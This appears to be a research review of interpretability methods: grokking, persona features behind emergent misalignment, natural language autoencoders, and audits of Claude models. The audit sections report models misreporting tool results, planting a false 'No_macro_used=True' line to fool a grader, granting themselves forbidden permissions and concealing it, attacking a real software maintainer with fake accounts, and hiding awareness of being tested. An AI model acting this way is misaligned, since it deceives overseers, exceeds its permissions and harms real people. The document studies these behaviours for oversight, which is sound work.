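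A smooth metric can also hide a change that matters. One proposed replacement for exact match was token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. If each digit were a token, an answer of 8,234 would be only one change away from the correct sum of 1,234, but it would be wrong by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that token edit distance correlated poorly with exact match when models had to unscramble words. Token edit distance improved steadily at first and then levelled off, so it was a poor guide to when models would start getting whole words right.

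Schaeffer and colleagues also used a statistic, the emergence score, to search a large collection of benchmarks for jumps in performance, and found few. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* questions their cutoff. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

Later studies found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, to test models as they trained. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores, including the probability of the correct answer. All three began to improve only when the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. The study therefore defines an emergent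 ability by the loss at which it appears rather than by the model's size.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. On an addition task, the runs fell into separate clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token. A circuit found in a run from one cluster may therefore not exist in a run from the other. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. So the choice of metric explains some apparent jumps but not all.

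### Gradual changes before a sudden improvement

A model's behaviour can also change suddenly after a gradual change inside it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 comes out as 37. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. The model soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, which suggests it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

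Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle, at five different frequencies. It combines the angles for the two inputs, a and b, using trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

where w sets the frequency. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, so that answer gets the highest total. A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

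Knowing the algorithm allowed the researchers to go back through training and measure how much of it was present. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the model's error when only the five frequencies remain, and excluded loss is its error when only those five are missing. Both changed steadily well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and they divided training into three phases:

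1. The model memorises the training pairs.
2. The circuit for the general algorithm forms, while the memorised answers remain.
3. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks parameters, removes the memorised answers.

The sudden improvement came only in the third phase, after the model had learned the algorithm. A researcher who tested only its answers during the second phase would have concluded that it was still just memorising, and one studying only the final weights would have found the algorithm but little trace of the earlier memorisation.

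*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out an important limitation of this method. Researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, so the measures are better for reconstructing how a known ability developed than for warning of an unknown one. The review also describes later work that explains grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. This account correctly predicted that a model can lose its general solution again ("ungrokking") or reach only a partial one. Researchers have since found grokking outside algorithmic tasks, but the review still considers grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

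### Persona features in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is harder to study because no single correct answer defines the behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended Betley and colleagues' experiments beyond insecure code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers from any of the fields produced broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

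To find out what had changed, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered with each feature and narrowed the list to ten that could both cause misalignment in the original GPT-4o and reduce it in the fine-tuned versions.

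The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters during pre-training, and that training on bad answers amplifies these personas because they make bad answers more likely. The personas also come with other bad behaviour, which would explain why the misalignment is so broad.

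However, no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model, and this mix differed between training datasets. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found a similar problem with scores for whole models. Across eight open models and 13 datasets, models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

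The toxic persona feature may also give early warning. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature had already become more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The internal measure therefore detected a change that the behavioural test missed. But the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had prompts that elicited it, and they acknowledge that most audits would be harder.

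### A shared direction and its limits

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) proposed that different misaligned models share one direction. They compared a model's average activations in misaligned and aligned answers, and used the difference to steer the model. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reported that directions from different training datasets had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

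Li and colleagues suspected that this similarity depended on the format of the data. Earlier researchers had mostly compared datasets in which a user asks for advice. Li's team rewrote some of these datasets as programming tasks in which a function returned the bad medical advice as text, then compared the directions from models trained on each version.

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
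|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction could make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Someone who had tested the shared direction only on advice datasets would have had no reason to expect the increase.

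Li and colleagues instead explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because they averaged the prompts in groups and reported the best layer for each model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

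They also argue that their results rule out a general evil persona. When they told the original models to be evil, the average correlation with distance was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results varied widely between models. In Olmo the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, while in Gemma 3 it was +0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning. The Olmo results are compatible with a persona account. A persona that becomes active more often on prompts resembling the training data would also fit both sets of findings.

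Neither the distance measure nor the shared direction worked reliably on reworded prompts. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of standard test questions, which hardly changes their meaning. Harmfulness scores for versions of the same question still had an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Distance barely predicted these differences. The correlation for the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 in one model to 0.69 in another. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness had higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.75, but these fell to between 0.33 and 0.42 on paraphrases.

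#### Other signs of a shared mechanism

Similar directions could still come from different components, so Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and ranked heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output.

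| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, especially in the financial and sports models. But these rates come from only nine prompts, and all three datasets consist of advice. Li and colleagues had also found similar directions within that format, so distinguishing their account from a shared circuit would require testing whether the same heads matter in a model trained on insecure code.

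Other reported signs of emergent misalignment have been harder to reproduce. Earlier work described an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes when misalignment appeared. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saved a checkpoint every five steps while training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw a similar turn once, around step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in misalignment and did not recur in later phases.

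Rao's team also found at first that about 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and that it then resisted further misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, and the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had realigned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Rao's team did not retest that result, but it needs the same control for length.

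### When the features and the behaviour disagree

If persona features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from its pre-training text. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find out what kind of text the features came from in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on good answers in medicine, law and security and another on bad answers, then compared the two with SAEs. The bad answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%.

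The changes resembled those in GPT-4o. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while features for refusals and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers chose about 30 features per model that looked relevant, and steering with 20% of them caused misalignment. Steering with one Gemma 3 feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect. But how much a feature changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering, so someone who ranked features by change alone would have picked the wrong ones.

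Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 features, which the team had selected from those that caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If these documents contain what the features represent, training on them should also make the model misaligned. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models on the documents, paired with suitable user prompts, and on new dialogues that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material. The results below are for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate.

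| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 human-written documents, tidied up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| 1,000 model-written dialogues based on such documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The dialogues produced more misalignment with far less incoherence. They also produced misalignment when they were based on documents selected with a different model's feature. Dialogues based on random documents produced only 4.0% misalignment, so the harmful content mattered as well as the dialogue format.

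This is the clearest case here for checking one method with another. Fine-tuning on the raw documents had moved 21 of the 23 features in the expected direction. The attribution had succeeded by that internal measure, and a researcher who relied on it alone could have concluded that such documents cause emergent misalignment. But tests of the model's behaviour showed that the documents were not enough to cause it.

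The reason remains unclear. The dialogues differ from the documents in format, but they were also written by a model, and Vetter and colleagues did not test human-written dialogues. Li and colleagues' results suggest that format matters, since bad advice also caused less misalignment when they rewrote it as code. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar effect in prompts, where how far the misalignment spread depended on whether the same harmful answers appeared as examples for the model to follow or as evidence from a third party.

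The model comparison is also limited because it uses an SAE trained beforehand. It can show that existing features have become stronger or weaker, but it would miss an entirely new feature created by fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues suggest looking for new features with crosscoders, which learn one set of features from both models together. They also had no access to the models' real pre-training data, so they searched a public collection of web pages instead. The search therefore shows what kind of text activates the features, but not which documents the models learned them from.

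### Should researchers work from the top down?

Some critics think these difficulties come from starting with small components. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no part has alone. They say AI researchers should not expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule.

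Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, can't be fully explained in an account short enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same. They expect short explanations to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are. They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them.

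Researchers who study mechanisms have two main replies. Nanda and colleagues argue that a high-level measure can show that a model is changing without explaining why. A language model's overall loss may fall smoothly while individual abilities jump, and explaining the delay in their addition model required a detailed account of the algorithm. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues write that they made faster progress on emergent misalignment with SAEs than with simpler forms of representation engineering, because the features immediately suggested hypotheses to test.

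Neither reply fully answers the argument about size, because the addition model has one layer and does one task, and ten persona features are far from a complete account of GPT-4o. But working from the top down also has trouble with unusual cases. The shared misalignment direction is the kind of high-level pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and it failed when the training data changed from advice to code.

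Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Haseeb and Tahir started from a high-level direction and then traced it to individual heads. They warn that the direction may partly reflect the style or content of the answers used to find it, all of which came from the medical model. An error in the direction would carry over into the choice of heads, so they had to test the heads separately by replacing them and measuring the model's answers.

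## Case reports from audits of commercial models

Anthropic tests each new Claude model before release and publishes the results in a report called a system card. In some of its 2026 audits, researchers applied several interpretation methods to the same behaviour. Nobody had planted most of these behaviours, so the researchers had no known explanation to check the methods against and had to compare them with one another.

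### Natural language autoencoders

Many of these cases began with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models. An NLA has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

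- The activation verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The researchers train both modules to bring the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

reconstruction error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

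If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80%, so 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations was not recovered from the descriptions.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two modules could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early experiments the text did turn to gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both modules on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text passage. This training brought the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4. The verbalizer therefore began by learning one model's guesses about what happens inside another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown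 biases.

The finished NLAs showed little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions can still be wrong. Naming the wrong Korean chronicle may lead the reconstructor to nearly the same activation as naming the right one, so training would hardly penalise the mistake.

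#### False descriptions

Mistakes of this kind are common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentioned. Given a couplet about a carrot, it quoted a line about a white jacket that was not there. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore follow a few rules when they read descriptions:

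- Trust the general theme more than specific details.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens.
- Check claims about the input against the input itself.
- Check claims about the model's reasoning with another method.

The first two rules come from comparing the descriptions with the original text, which showed that thematic and recurring claims were more often true. The researchers also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

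All this evidence concerns claims about the input. Auditors mostly want to know what a model plans or suspects, and they cannot check claims about that against the input text. Recurrence may help less there, because a verbalizer could make the same mistaken inference from several similar activations. The researchers warn that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, might infer things that the activation does not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do that.

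#### An audit of the model with a hidden objective

The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this version by questioning it and using various tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws.

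Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Agents with neither succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models. The NLA's training text did not mention those biases, but the NLA started as a copy of a model that had learned about them.

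This is an advantage over SAEs, which did not reliably help in any version of the test. But most audits with an NLA still failed, even though the researchers read activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual habits but never the reward models behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not have such earlier work to help them choose a layer.

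The NLA also did little to increase the number of habits agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. When agents could search only the pre-training documents, ordinary text search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

### Three cases from Claude Opus 4.6

#### Planning a rhyme

Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

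To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verse stopped making sense, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

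In a stricter test, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The plan in Opus 4.6 may lie mainly in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

The steering result also has a simpler explanation. A direction made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered with the difference between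 the two versions, which produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. The edit did not favour any particular number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Replies in the wrong language

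Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to explain the Russian reply, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed it to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

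The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Here the NLA descriptions suggested where to look, but the training data provided much stronger evidence. Measuring how much of the behaviour those examples caused would require retraining the model without them. The match also does not show that the model formed a belief about the user's native language, since the model may only have learned to associate certain English phrases with Russian answers.

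#### A misreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Someone who saw only the reply might conclude that the tool had returned 491, or that the model had deliberately misrepresented the result.

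The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

They checked the first part with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The early answer and the tool's result both influenced the final reply, but the early answer did so more. The graph therefore supports the account of where 491 came from. It does not similarly test the mention of deception, which might reflect something in the activation or be the verbalizer's own comment on a wrong report.

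### Hidden motives in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes cases where internal evidence contradicted what the model had written. In one case, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe, the model was told to complete a task without macros. It used a macro and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. None of its written output discussed this, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task.

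The script alone shows that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it, while the evidence for a motive comes from the NLA. The model could have written the same line out of a habit of confirming that it has followed each instruction, so the claim about its motive needs support from another method.

Another case had more support because two methods gave consistent evidence. Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself permission to edit something off limits, then removed the evidence and described this as innocent tidying. The news site Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that internal features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and that a verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

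The agreement between features and description is stronger evidence than either alone. But both methods read the model's activations, so both could be wrong in the same way if those activations represented concealment as a topic without causing the model to conceal anything. Steering against the features and checking whether the model still concealed its actions would help settle this.

### Does the model recognise a test?

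Developers judge a model largely by how it behaves in tests, so they need to know whether it behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The simplest way to check for this recognition is to look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but results from NLAs suggest that this misses many cases.

In one of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested, but the NLA's description included the words "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

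To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from 50 random tokens in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic gives these rates for Opus 4.6:

| Source of transcripts | NLA signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
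| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never mentioned a test in the destructive-coding transcripts. The benchmark figure is harder to interpret because the descriptions sometimes named SWE-bench, and a model can recognise the format of a familiar benchmark without concluding that it is being tested.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. Adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering the opposite way lowered it. They also rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a request from someone in a laboratory. The rate fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

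These checks support comparisons between conditions, but not the percentages, which depend on how many tokens are sampled. Suppose each description has an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test. Sampling 50 tokens would flag 22% of transcripts, while sampling 10 would flag 5%. The measure also misses some awareness that the model states openly, so an auditor who used an NLA instead of searching the written reasoning would lose some cases. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the search did. The sample of 50 tokens often missed the relevant sentence, and even descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence did not mention a test.

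#### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. The audit therefore combined a search for unspoken awareness of testing with an intervention to find out whether that awareness affected the model's behaviour.

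Unspoken test awareness has remained a concern in later models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading, which the model did not always put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses another measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos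 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures are not comparable with the 16% and 26% for Opus 4.6, which counted any mention of a test, whether or not it affected a choice. A judge reading a transcript cannot see what the model would have done without awareness of being tested, so figures under the new definition do not establish cause and effect, although the wording suggests they do. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

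A small outside experiment, reported in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), measured such an effect directly. It gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The result is relevant to the November card because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two 5.2 models as the same underlying model with different safeguards. However, the experiment used a single artificial task, and the researcher calls the work very tentative.

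The same work also showed the risk of trusting a model's account of what it has done. When an automated grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating on a few other tasks, the model's explanations made the flags look like grader errors. Peralice then compared the explanations with the code and found that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

### Problems with relying on case reports

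Researchers naturally publish the cases that taught them something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several where an NLA led to a useful hypothesis, but readers can't judge how reliable the method is without also knowing how often it led to a wrong one. Lindsey and colleagues did report a success rate for their attribution graphs.

A second method cannot fully replace a known answer. In the language case, the researchers found the faulty examples they had predicted, which is about as close to confirmation as an audit of a real model gets. Most claims about a model's motives cannot be checked this way. When a feature, a description and a researcher's intuition all suggest concealment, they may agree because each reflects how people would usually interpret the behaviour.

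The developer also controls most of the evidence. Anthropic trained the models, built the NLAs, chose the cases and wrote the system cards. Outsiders can use the NLA code and the trained NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, but they cannot repeat the Claude experiments without access to Claude's activations. One partial remedy is an agreement that Anthropic signed with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. METR receives a wide range of transcripts and may question staff, who are free to share confidential information.

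### The UK AI Security Institute's replay of an attack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has studied another such incident from outside the company. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

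During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", which suggested that it attacked because it thought the people were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated tools.

On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it a direct question about the situation.

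The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued or prepared an attack in all 25 runs. If a mistaken belief about the maintainer had caused the attack, correcting it should have made the model stop at least some of the time.

An explicit instruction had much more effect than the facts did. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. Its behaviour could therefore change, but its answers about harm poorly predicted when it would.

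The size of the mismatch between what the models said and what they did depended on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch. An auditor who asked only that question could have concluded that the other models acted in line with what they said.

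#### Reasons that justify the action

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. The most common in Mythos 5's answers, at 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks, but they lacked the training details to test that.

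Such reasoning can mislead anyone who uses it to monitor a model. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, an automated monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. The model's internals might contradict that reasoning. In the June card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions while its activations indicated that it recognised them as transgressive. Those analyses predate the July attack, so they cannot show what the model represented during it.

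The institute's evidence came mainly from written reasoning and answers to questions, and these differed on test awareness too. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it described the exercise at least partly as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The model may have recognised the test without writing so, or it may have worked it out only when asked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer NLAs to follow-up questions partly because a question can prompt the model to draw new inferences from the whole conversation.

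This uncertainty affects how to interpret the improvement in newer models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in those scenarios, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the newer models also recognised the scenarios as alignment tests far more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the change. Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing in it is real.

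## How to combine methods

When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, researchers used NLA descriptions to form a hypothesis about the cause, then searched the training data and found the faulty examples it predicted. Researchers can plan checks like this before they begin if they know how strong a claim each method can support.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability, using a chat model's refusals as an example.

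| Level | Question about refusals | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Probes, SAE feature labels, attention patterns |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? | Activation patching, deletion, steering |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, would a particular change have made it refuse? | Tests of whether a component is necessary |

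Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. A probe can predict refusals from activations that play no part in causing them. Raising the refusal rate across a set of prompts by steering does not show what would have happened on any particular prompt.

Rerunning exactly the same prompt with one activation changed may not be enough to reach the counterfactual level. Other components may compensate for the change, so the researcher has to decide whether to let them respond or hold them at their original values. Joshi and colleagues leave open when activation patching gives a true counterfactual answer.

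A pilot study measured how well the wording of interpretability papers fits the methods behind it. Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers. It rated the level of claim that each method could support and the level that the wording implied. For example, a probing result worded as "the model encodes X" was two levels too strong, and a patching result worded as "the circuit" was one level too strong.

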